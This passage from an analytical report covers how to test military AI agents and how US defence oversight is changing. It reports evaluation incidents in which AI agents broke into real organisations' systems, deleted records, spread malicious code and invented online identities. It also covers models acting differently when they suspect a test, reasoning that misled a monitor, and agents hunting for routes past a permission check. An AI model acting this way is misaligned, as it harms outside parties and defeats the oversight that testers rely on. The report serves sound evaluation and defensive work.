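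| Composition | Testers can measure and explain how the whole differs from its parts | Run each agent alone, then all of them together |
| Interfaces | Testers can observe and test the messages between agents | Alter a message and watch the next agent |
| Tracing | Testers can find where a failure began and how it spread | Plant an error in one agent's output |
| Emergence | Testers can detect abilities or goals that arise only in the group | Look for behaviour that no agent shows alone |

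None of the ten claims concerns the operator's ability to supervise the agent. Richard and colleagues left that out because testing it requires experiments with people and a stable measure of how the agent behaves. This omission is large because the department's promises depend heavily on human oversight. Planners can partly address it with the methods for testing operators, such as planting errors in the agent's proposals and counting how many the officer stops. Many of the methods the paper lists come from recent research that nobody has tried in a military headquarters, so a plan that adopts one should include a trial of the method itself.

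### Scoring the whole trajectory

To score an agent's trajectory, testers need a log of every step, including which tool the agent used, what inputs it gave the tool and what the tool returned. They can then check whether the agent chose the right tool, entered the right coordinates, took the steps in a valid order and caused any effect it could not undo.

Exact scripts make poor standards, because the planner can reasonably check the weather before or after it reads the reports. Rules on sequences allow for this. For the airspace check, a rule might be that if the planner sends a flight plan for an area at time *t*, the log must contain a clearance for the same area at some time *s*, where

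*t* − 10 minutes ≤ *s* ≤ *t*,

and no cancellation between *s* and *t*. A short program can apply this to every run, however the agent words its messages. The rule also remains usable if the developer replaces the language model inside the agent.

Suppose the planner attempts 100 tasks. It returns a usable photograph in 92, obeys every rule in 81, and does both in 78. A score that counted only usable photographs would be 14 percentage points too high, because the planner broke a rule in 14 of those 92 tasks. Testers should report those 14 separately from the 8 tasks that produced no usable photograph, because the commander might tolerate a missing photograph much more easily than a drone in the path of artillery shells.

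People need to judge some steps, such as the planner's decision to trust an old report. Reviewing 300 tasks of 40 steps each, at 30 seconds per step, would take 100 hours. A practical plan would have programs check whatever they can and people review every run that broke a rule, plus a random sample of the rest.

### Checking permission before an action

A rule applied to the log finds a violation after it has happened. For actions with serious consequences, engineers can place a permission check between the agent and its tools. This separate software examines each proposed action and blocks forbidden ones. Richard and colleagues describe several versions. In one, engineers formally verify a policy before deployment, and the software then only has to check each action against it.

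The rule has to be precise enough for software to apply. "Keep the main attack protected" is too vague, but "nobody moves a screening unit within two hours of an attack without the commander's approval" would have caught the dangerous reassignment. Such rules won't cover most open-ended military judgement.

Testers should try to get forbidden actions past the check by every route the agent has. For example, a planner that cannot send a flight plan directly might be able to add the flight to the drone crew's task list or ask another agent to send it. Testers should also count how many legitimate actions the check blocks, because crews may switch off a check that keeps interrupting them. They also need to watch what the agent does after a refusal. It should report the problem or find a permitted alternative rather than keep looking for a way around the rule.

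When the check passes requests to an officer for approval, the approval rate is hard to interpret because it rises both when the agent improves and when the officer stops reading the requests. Testers can tell which has happened by planting a few requests that the officer should refuse.

### AI judges and their errors

Because people cannot read thousands of trajectories, developers increasingly have another language model read them. This AI judge receives written criteria and the log of a trajectory, then gives a verdict. Richard and colleagues cite research in which some judges that gather their own evidence were nearly as reliable as human reviewers on software tasks.

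The same review cites less encouraging results. In the first expert-labeled benchmark of judges for agent trajectories, no judge did well on every type of task. Verdicts changed when researchers reworded the criteria without changing their meaning. When researchers altered an agent's written reasoning but not its actions, false-positive rates rose by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues therefore consider judges better suited to exploring results and sorting runs for review than to certifying a system.

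Testers can measure a judge's errors and correct for them. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs are unsafe. The judge flags 80% of the unsafe runs and, by mistake, 5% of the safe ones. It therefore flags about 88 runs, fewer than half of which are unsafe, and misses 10 unsafe ones. The apparent rate of unsafe runs is 8.75% when the true rate is 5%. If *c* is the share of unsafe runs that the judge flags and *f* the share of safe runs that it flags, then

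true rate = (flagged rate − *f*) / (*c* − *f*) = (0.0875 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.05.

People have to label a random sample of runs to estimate *c* and *f*, and the sample must include runs the judge passed. The correction holds only while those two rates stay the same. A new version of the agent that explained its actions more persuasively could lower *c*, and the agent's safety score would then improve even though its behaviour had not. Testers can check for this by giving the judge the same runs twice, once with the agent's explanations and once with only its actions and their results.

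### How small errors add up

If an agent gets each step right with probability *q*, its errors are independent and any error spoils the task, the chance of completing *n* steps is *q*ⁿ:

| Chance that a step is right | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

By this formula, an agent that gets 99% of single steps right would fail most 100-step tasks. To complete 90% of them, it could make only about one error in 950 steps.

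Assuming that errors are independent can make the formula much too pessimistic. Agents often notice their errors, for instance when a tool returns an error message. If the planner repaired 80% of its mistakes before they mattered, its effective error rate would fall from 1% to 0.2% per step, and it would complete 82% of the 100-step tasks. Errors may also cluster in a few hard tasks. Suppose the planner errs on 10% of steps in one task out of ten, and never in the others. Its average error rate is still 1% per step, but it completes 90% of tasks instead of the 37% the formula predicts.

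The formula can also underestimate the failure rate, because an early error may cause later ones. Suppose a task fails if the planner makes three or more errors. With independent errors on 1% of steps, about 8% of 100-step tasks would fail. But if the planner's first error leaves it with a false picture of the battlefield, and it then gets 20% of the remaining steps wrong, about 59% would fail. Testers who supplied correct information before every step would measure the 1% error rate but miss the 20% rate that follows a first error.

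Test planners should therefore test complete tasks of several lengths and use single-step tests to find the causes of failures. A complete run counts as one trial in sample-size calculations, however many steps it contains. If the AI planner completes ten out of ten long tasks, the zero-failure rule supports only the claim, with 95% confidence, that its success rate is at least 74%.

### Memory as an unannounced change

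Richard and colleagues describe a case in which an agent maintains a picture of the sea around a group of warships and passes it from one watch officer to the next. The agent also passes on its own inferences without marking them as such, so the new officer cannot tell which contacts a sensor detected and which the agent inferred. No software has changed, so nothing triggers a retest. Freezing the agent's memory would keep the test results valid but defeat the system's purpose, which is to carry knowledge between watches.

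The test plan can treat the state of the memory as a factor. Testers might run the same tasks on the patrol planner with an empty memory, after a week of realistic use and after eight weeks. If it completed 90%, 94% and 78% of the tasks, memory would help at first and later hurt performance, and the army could clear or review the memory every few weeks. To find the cause, testers could repeat the failed tasks with parts of the memory removed, which is much easier if the planner records the source and date of each item.

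Testers need a separate test of whether corrections take effect throughout the system. Suppose the planner has noted that a bridge is destroyed, and an officer then tells it that engineers have repaired it. The planner may update its original note while a summary or another agent's copy still lists the bridge as destroyed. Testers could plant 20 false facts, correct them, and count how many still influence plans ten minutes later.

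After fielding the planner, the army could keep an exact copy of the version the official approved, including its memory at that time, and periodically give the copy some of the same tasks as the planner in service. Differences between their plans show that something has changed, though people still have to judge which plans are better.

### Testing several agents together

When one agent divides a task among others, the combined result can be wrong even if each part is sound. Richard and colleagues give the example of a planning system with separate agents for supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. Each agent produces a valid plan, but the three plans assume that friendly troops are in different places. Testing each agent separately cannot reveal this conflict, because it appears only when the plans are combined. The staff officers who used to write these plans would probably have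 noticed it while talking to each other.

Errors can also seem more certain as agents pass them on. For example, an intelligence agent writes that a bridge "may be damaged", a summarising agent shortens this to "damaged", and a route agent treats the bridge as unusable. Testers can plant such an error at one handover and record how far it spreads, which agents flag it and whether the final plan mentions any uncertainty. They should repeat this at different handovers, because the arrangement of the agents affects whether an error spreads.

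Having one agent check another may help less than the checker's overall miss rate suggests. Suppose a planning agent makes a serious error in 5% of tasks, and a checking agent misses 10% of serious errors in general. If it missed the planner's errors at the same rate, 0.5% of tasks would end with an undetected error. But if both agents use the same language model and the checker therefore misses 60% of the planner's errors, 3% of tasks would end with one. Testers need to measure the checker's miss rate on errors the planner has actually made.

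A group of agents may not be secure either, even if each agent is secure alone. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time by combining two models, each of which complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. An attacker deliberately combining models is different from a headquarters system, but the result is a good reason to have the red team attack the complete group. For the same reason, testers should retest the group after any change to its agents or to who reports to whom, even if every agent has passed alone.

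Changing how agents are arranged may also make less difference than designers hope. Richard and colleagues cite work finding that, for seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported improvements were smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. A programme that compares two arrangements therefore has to measure that variation first, by running each one repeatedly on the same tasks.

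### Keeping a test inside the test

In summer 2026, two organisations disclosed that agents in their cybersecurity tests had acted against real targets. On 30 July, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Its longer assessment in September added a fourth incident, from January. In the exercises, the models had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. One model mistook a real company for the fictional target because the names were almost identical, and deleted some of the company's records. Another uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

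The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a separate incident in late July, after deliberately giving agents internet access so that they could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (about 3%). The 8% average across all the models tested would have been a poor estimate for either. In the most serious case, the agent invented online identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence of lasting harm.

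In both sets of tests, the models ran without some of their usual safeguards, so the rates do not apply to ordinary use. But a military agent under test may be connected to systems that move aircraft or order supplies, where a mistake could be worse. The test team should therefore connect the agent to a copy of the headquarters network. Before the first run, the team should try to reach the real network from inside the copy, because an agent that has been told it is isolated may still be able to reach it.

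Several other faults contributed, and a test plan can address each of them:

- *Undefined limits*: none of Anthropic's instructions specified which systems the model could attack. When researchers replayed one incident from partway through, Claude Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69% of cases. A notice on the company's system that access was forbidden reduced this to 23%, mostly harmless reading, and a firm instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.
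- *Tasks with no permitted solution*: some of AISI's instructions wrongly led the agent to conclude that it could succeed only by going beyond the task. Testers should solve every task themselves first.
- *No way to stop*: an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke its own target and tried to abandon the exercise, then tried seven more times. A faulty test program prevented it, and it went on to enter an outside system.
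- *Late detection*: AISI's general security monitoring noticed unusual traffic after the fact, because nobody had built monitoring to follow the test as it ran. The team then stopped all runs within an hour.
- *Traces left between runs*: one of AISI's agents left accounts and messages on a public website, and later agents found and used them. Runs that seemed separate were therefore not independent.

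Logs are essential for finding such problems, but a search of the logs can miss some. Anthropic first reviewed about 141,000 records and missed the fourth incident because it had overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. A military test team should keep its own list of what each run could connect to instead of reconstructing it later.

### When a model suspects a test

An agent may detect that it is being tested from an unrealistic name, an empty network or a task that looks like an exercise. It may then behave differently than it would in use. It might be more careful, which would make the results look too good, or more reckless, because it infers that its actions will not hurt anybody.

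Claude Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly in its reasoning that the internet it had reached was a simulation. Anthropic at first took this to explain the model's actions, but withdrew that explanation in September. When researchers replayed parts of the incident and made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted in much the same way. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Other copies of the model, shown the same evidence piece by piece without the task's history, were much more likely to see it as a sign that the system was real. A model's written reasoning about its situation is therefore weak evidence of why it acted.

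The model's reasoning also misled a new monitor that Anthropic tried on the records of the incidents. Mythos 5's repeated statements about a simulation led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring, so it missed the case. An AI judge that reads an agent's reasoning can be misled in the same way.

Newer models did better when Anthropic recreated the situation. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of the recreated exercises, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in about 30%. However, the newer models took these actions only after stating, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated. The experiment does not show what they would have done on a real network, and Anthropic is cautious about applying the results outside the simulation.

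Suppose the patrol planner breaks no rules in 300 test runs. If it behaves the same way in tests and in service, testers can claim with 95% confidence that it breaks rules in no more than 1% of tasks. But if it recognises 90% of the tests and always obeys the rules when it does, only the other 30 runs are evidence of how it behaves in service, and the limit rises to about 10%. Nobody knows what share of the tests it recognises, so testers who quote the 1% limit should state that it assumes the planner behaves the same way in tests and in service.

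Military exercises make the problem worse, because messages usually carry a label so that nobody mistakes them for real orders, and the agent can read it too. On a fully isolated network, testers can leave the label out and brief the people involved separately. They can also run matched scenarios that differ only in clues that they are tests. If the planner broke a rule in 2% of runs with an exercise label and 8% without one, 8% would be the safer figure to plan with, although even the unlabelled runs might contain clues that nobody had noticed.

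The best comparison for the test runs is the planner's work on real tasks. Before letting the planner send anything to a drone, the army could have it draft plans for actual patrols while officers continue to make their own. Testers could check these drafts against the same rules they applied to the test runs, and look for violations that are more common in the drafts.

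## From test results to a fielding decision

When testing ends, an official must decide whether to field the system. Test scores are seldom enough for that decision because they only describe what happened in the test. The official also needs reasons to believe that the system will do as well with other soldiers, in other places and against an enemy who wants it to fail.

### Pass marks and assurance cases

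A pass mark is a required result that planners set before testing. For example, the invented drone unit might have to report at least 60% of armoured vehicles when the enemy uses nets or decoys. Anyone can check whether the unit met the mark, and a programme manager cannot claim it passed if it didn't. But a pass mark covers only what testers measured. The drone could meet every mark on the range and still fail in service because the contractor had changed its processor or the test woods looked nothing like those where the enemy operates.

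An assurance case, by contrast, argues from evidence to the claim that a system is fit for a stated use. Passing a test is one piece of evidence in it, and its writers also have to explain why a result on the range should hold in war. A full case for the drone would contain many claims. One of them might look like this:

| Part | Content (invented) |
|---|---|
| Claim | In woodland, by day or at dusk, the unit will report at least 60% of armoured vehicles in time when the enemy uses nets or decoys |
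| Evidence | On 24 patrols the unit passed 240 such vehicles and reported 158 (66%) in time; version records show that the army will field the model it tested |
| Argument | Allowing for similar results within a patrol, the test supports a rate of at least 61% with 80% confidence; the test woods and nets resemble the enemy's |
| Remaining doubt | Testers used two woods near the range and the army's own nets |

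The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the test woods and nets resemble the enemy's, because no measurement supports it. A critic could begin by splitting the results by wood. Suppose the unit reported 89 of 120 vehicles (74%) in a pine plantation and 69 of 120 (58%) in a mixed wood. A gap that large would occur by chance about 15% of the time if the two woods were equally hard. But if the gap is real, the unit falls short of 60% in mixed woodland, which may be where the enemy is. The test included 240 vehicles but sampled only two woods.

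The army could strengthen this link by flying more patrols, with captured nets, over a third wood chosen by somebody outside the programme. It could narrow the claim and approve the drone only for plantations. It could also field the drone everywhere but warn commanders that a lack of alerts over mixed forest does not mean the forest is empty. An official who saw only that the drone had passed would not know about these choices.

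Setting out the links also helps planners see where more testing would be most useful. Suppose the official is 95% sure that testers scored the patrols correctly, 90% sure that the fielded version will match the tested one, and 70% sure that the woods and nets are similar enough. The official can be at most 70% sure that all three are true. If no two of them could be false together, the figure is 55% (100 − 5 − 10 − 30). Perfect scoring would raise the 55% to 60% and leave the 70% unchanged, so the money would be better spent on testing in another wood.

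### The framework proposed in April 2025

In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) proposed a way for American programmes to build such cases. Most of them worked at CDAO, and the others at two research organisations, MITRE and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. Every case in their framework supports the same main claim, that within its defined scope, the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. Each programme breaks this claim down into narrower ones that suit its own system.

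The work has three phases. To prepare, a programme describes the mission, the system and its foreseeable misuse, writes its claims, and decides what evidence each claim needs and how reviewers will judge the case. To establish assurance, it runs tests, simulations and audits, fixes the problems it finds, checks the fixes, and submits the case for review and acceptance. After fielding, it monitors the system, controls versions, and reassesses it regularly, after major changes and when unexpected risks appear.

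A single case can expose dangers that separate reviews miss. Kapusta and colleagues give the example of a robot that could move unsafely if an enemy showed it a specially designed pattern. Security testers might look only for ordinary software flaws, and a safety board might check only the mechanical parts, so both could approve the robot. Separate reviews also waste time, because developers may have to rerun tests or rewrite the same report for each office.

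According to the paper, the framework would speed up fielding because developers would know from the start what they had to show. This is plausible, but the paper includes no worked example or measurement of time saved. It also does not set an acceptable level of performance or risk, or specify who should review a case, which are the decisions programmes and testers are most likely to argue about.

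### Cases written to justify a decision

The main objection to assurance cases is that their writers start with a conclusion and look for evidence to support it. If leaders have already decided to field a system, program staff can select favourable results, explain away the others and produce a persuasive document.

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a recent safety case, which is an assurance case about safety. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the safety case had missed the key dangers. The people responsible for it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the case as paperwork.

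The American framework has a related weakness. It defines a system as "assured" when stakeholders are confident enough in the main claim and have accepted the case. Programmes must repeat the second phase until they obtain that acceptance, and there is no step at which an official permanently rejects a system. If reviewers wrongly accept an unsound case one time in ten, and their errors are independent, a programme that submits the same case five times has a 41% chance of getting it accepted. Real resubmissions should contain improvements, but reviewers may also grow tired of refusing them.

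*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) describes a similar danger in the standards themselves. It argues that governments evaluating general-purpose AI models for national security are heading for a "race to the bottom" in which they accept lower safety thresholds. It proposes holding these models to assurance frameworks based on established risk thresholds. The paper therefore supports assurance cases, provided programmes cannot choose a threshold to suit the system they already have.

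Defenders of assurance cases can offer safeguards such as independent reviewers whose job is to find flaws in the argument. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, but Haddon-Cave found that the adviser had not done its checking properly. Reviewers need time, access to the raw data and the authority to refuse to sign off.

A programme could also keep a record of counter-evidence, listing every result that weakens a claim, the programme's response and the name of the person who accepted it. For the drone, the record would include the 51 vehicles missed in the mixed wood. The official would then see them even if the summary gave only the average.

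An approval without an expiry date continues until somebody withdraws it, which may mean admitting a mistake. If the drone's approval lapsed after six months, or as soon as the enemy introduced a new type of net, somebody would have to make a new case for it. The framework requires reassessment but does not make approval lapse if the reassessment isn't done.

Fixing pass marks in advance supports all these safeguards. A programme can still meet its marks honestly by testing in easy conditions, but its assurance case has to justify the choice of conditions as well as report the score.

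### Access to data and models

How much of this evidence testers can produce depends on the access that the programme manager writes into the contract, ideally while companies are still competing for the work. For the drone, the contract might provide:

| What testers receive | What they can do with it |
|---|---|
| Training images, or detailed records of them | Check for leakage; find conditions the developer did not cover |
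| The model's parameters | Run white-box attacks; try formal methods |
| Notice of every new version | Match each result to the version that produced it |
| Complete logs | Find where a failure began; look for drift |
| Permission to attack the system | Use a red team without breaching the licence |

Without these, testers could still fly patrols and count reports, but they would struggle to explain a failure or predict where else it might occur. GAO surveyed ten military organisations for its October 2026 report. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog summary of that report, an Air Force respondent complained that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. Each organisation reported on only one use of AI, so the survey cannot show how common the complaint is.

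CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) recommends that contracts require developers to share information about their designs, including which parts use AI techniques that are hard to test. Otherwise users and testers may face undisclosed "hidden AI". CNAS also advises the department to identify such systems by the characteristics that make them hard to test, rather than rely on a broad definition of AI or vendors' self-reports.

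The Department of War has since made its own data easier to obtain. Under the January 2026 strategy, an office that denies a data request from CDAO has seven days to justify the refusal to the under secretary for research and engineering. Programme managers must also buy modular systems, documented well enough for another company to connect to them. Modular design may help testers attach recording equipment, but it does not give them a contractor's training data. The strategy makes its 30-day target for new models a primary criterion for choosing suppliers, and the department could do the same for testers' access.

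The presidential memorandum of June 2026 may help with this. According to the Council on Foreign Relations analysis *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the memorandum brings the testing of advanced models inside the national security agencies and makes assurance a contract term. The memorandum's value to testers will depend on whether contracting officers turn general words such as "reliable" and "controllable" into specific rights, like those in the table.

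### Ranges, computing and testers

A woodland patrol needs a drone, a range, tanks and trained analysts on the same day. If each is available on 80% of days, independently of the others, all four are available on only 41% of days. Better scheduling can therefore be worth as much as new equipment. *Solving The Wrong Problem*, a U.S. Army article about the Army Test and Evaluation Command, describes how testing may stop when one centre's cold chamber breaks down, even though another centre has an equivalent chamber free. The command is building a shared data system that could help planners find spare capacity.

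CNAS also recommends giving testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools, so that each programme does not have to build its own model of the enemy. It would revise test safety rules too, because a failure of an uncrewed system does not put a crew at risk. Both changes could speed up testing without reducing it. According to Bot Mutiny, a Marine Corps respondent told GAO that the department's tools for responsible AI were not available in the classified environment.

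The shortage of expertise is an old problem. In 2023, the National Academies' study of Air Force testing recommended that the service appoint a general or senior civilian to champion AI testing. American testers have since gained the DOD manual and guidebooks described above. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* describes the Air Force Test Pilot School's first course on testing AI, which the school ran with Stanford University. But the department has not fully defined or identified its AI workforce, so it cannot know how many skilled testers it lacks. GAO's recommendation that it take this step was still open in May 2026.

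CDAO's Responsible AI Division may stay short of staff for some time. According to Oliverio, it had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and Bot Mutiny reports that CDAO was unlikely to fill the others while it reorganised. Bot Mutiny also reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April. The council that coordinates this work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department said collaboration would have helped with problems they ran into during that time. The department agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the division's staffing.

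Automation could eventually replace some testers, but a 2025 War on the Rocks article warns against cutting staff before the tools are reliable. It notes that few projects have demonstrated true operational testing with model-based methods in changing battlefield conditions. A department that cuts testers too early could be left without the people or the technology to evaluate its AI.

### Independence after the 2025 cuts

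A programme manager whose career depends on fielding the drone on time has a reason to accept a weak argument about how the drone will perform in woods. Testers who report to someone other than the programme manager can more easily reject it. Congress created DOT&E in 1983 to provide this independence at the top of the Defense Department.

On 27 May 2025, Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered deep cuts to the office. He said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that hindered rapid deployment. According to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), the department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

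The office lost a much larger share of its staff than of its programmes. The later figures below come from tables by GAO, and the figure of 126 posts from Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), which notes that 106 of them were filled:

| | Before the cuts | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 | 45 |
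| Programmes on the oversight list | 265 | 173 | 173 (2025 list) |
| Programmes per post | 2.1 | 5.8 | 3.8 |

The posts include administrative staff, so the last row is only a rough guide to workload. But staff told GAO they had to oversee more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They said this made troops more likely to receive weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls". They also lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped.

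Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports other changes that may matter for AI. The reorganisation closed the directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, although new units for cyber and space grew faster than most of the office. It also abolished deputy director posts whose rank had put their holders on roughly equal terms with two-star generals. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track route, the middle tier of acquisition. The office's staff feared the armed services could use that route to avoid operational tests.

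The evidence of harm is incomplete. Much of it comes from the remaining staff, who know the work best but also have an interest in getting more colleagues. Some programmes left the oversight list because they had finished testing or the department had cancelled them. The armed services still have their own test agencies, and GAO identified no system that was fielded with a fault because of the cuts. The absence of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because finding and recording such faults is DOT&E's job.

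Congress has responded, but with little visible effect so far. The 2026 defence authorisation act requires the secretary to request enough money for the office to carry out its legal duties. Congress also gave the office 60 days to report on how the reorganisation had affected testing, but by May 2026 the office had missed that deadline.

Outsiders have also lost a way to check the office's work. Elizabeth Warren and Donald Norcross, two Democratic members of Congress, complained in a letter (Senator Warren's office, 2026) that all of the testing office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reported the removal on 31 August. The law still requires the director to give Congress an unclassified version of the annual report. The office may still publish new reports,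 but until it restores the old ones, test planners outside government cannot easily learn from other programmes' failures.

Other oversight of AI has moved closer to the people responsible for speed. CDAO reported directly to the deputy secretary until August 2025, according to GAO. It now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, who also oversees DTE&A. The January strategy put the same under secretary in charge of setting up the Barrier Removal Board. The under secretary may use these powers well, but a tester who objects to a waiver may have to appeal to the official who wants it.

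### The case for learning through use

The Department of War's January strategy treats military AI as a race that the faster learner will win. Small teams are to give systems to operators, collect feedback within days and release updates faster than an enemy can adapt. Hegseth described the trade-off in a November 2025 speech, reported by Defense News: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

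The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) considers it plausible that the United States could overtake China without matching its centrally directed mobilisation, if it learns faster, integrates new systems faster and replaces what does not work. The paper also warns that the US plan could fail in practice.

No test plan covers every condition that matters to a learned model, which strengthens the argument for fielding the drone early. A brigade that flew it ten times a day would complete 70 patrols in a week, compared with 48 in the whole operational test, all over the right forest and against the enemy's own nets. If fielding is delayed, soldiers could also die in ambushes that an imperfect drone would have revealed.

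### The case for independent testing first

Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the barriers to adopting AI were overdue for removal, but they criticize the department for not also building the capacity to evaluate what it was adopting. In May 2026 it went from allowing one company's advanced models on its most highly classified networks to allowing eight companies' models, without a matching increase in evaluation staff or infrastructure. They add that rushing can undermine adoption, because operators will avoid a model if nobody has found out how it fails. The department also missed its July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* likewise identifies the lack of proper evaluation and benchmarks as the core problem in rapid adoption.

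Learning through use also works only if somebody notices the failures. Seventy patrols over enemy territory would produce a lot of video but very little evidence about missed vehicles.

The strategy's measures may not reveal such failures. The strategy directs CDAO to track how quickly projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions, and makes future funding depend mainly on use and mission impact. Use may rise because a system is good or because its operators trust it too much. Mission impact is a better measure, but only if someone compares results from units with and without the system. A team whose funding depends on high figures should not be the only one collecting them.

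Some proposals would suit both sides. The Pentagon's first AI chief, quoted by Air &amp; Space Forces Magazine, suggested training specialists to test AI in their own units, because updates cannot always go back to a central facility "in the heat of war". These specialists would work quickly and know the local conditions, but would probably answer to the commander who wanted the update. An independent agency could reduce that conflict of interest by setting their tests and checking a sample of the results.

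Several of CNAS's proposed reforms would reveal problems earlier. Operators would work alongside developers from the start, and engineers would help turn principles such as "equitability" into quantities testers can measure. GAO's 13 recommendations of December 2025 have a similar aim, but according to the letter from Senator Warren's office, the department had not addressed any of them by August 2026.

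### Evidence that would divide the two sides

Much of the dispute is about facts that the department could collect, such as how long each programme waits for contracts, data, security approval and independent tests. If an AI system takes 12 months to reach troops, removing independent tests would save little time if they account for six weeks of that, but the case for speed is much stronger if they account for eight months.

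Officials could also count how often independent tests lead to a repair, a restriction or a cancellation. If the last 50 tests changed nothing, it would be hard to justify delaying the next system for another test. If a third of the tests revealed serious faults that the developer had missed, fielding a system without independent testing would look reckless.

A direct comparison would be more convincing. For systems where early use carries little danger, the department could randomly choose which to field immediately and which to test independently first. After six months, outside assessors could use the same methods to look for serious faults in both groups, and record the benefits of earlier use. If they found such faults in 6 of 20 systems fielded immediately and 2 of 20 tested first, a difference at least that large, in either direction, would occur by chance nearly one time in four even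 if testing had no effect. If the true rates were 30% and 10%, the department would need about 62 systems in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

That trial would be large but possible for a department with 378 reported uses of AI. Most of those uses are probably less dangerous than choosing targets, so the results might not apply to weapons. For weapons, the department would have to rely on the other records and on faults that testers plant to see whether operators notice them in ordinary use. Learning through use would deserve much more trust if operators found most of the planted faults within days. If most were still unnoticed after a month, the critics would have good evidence that somebody needs to test first.
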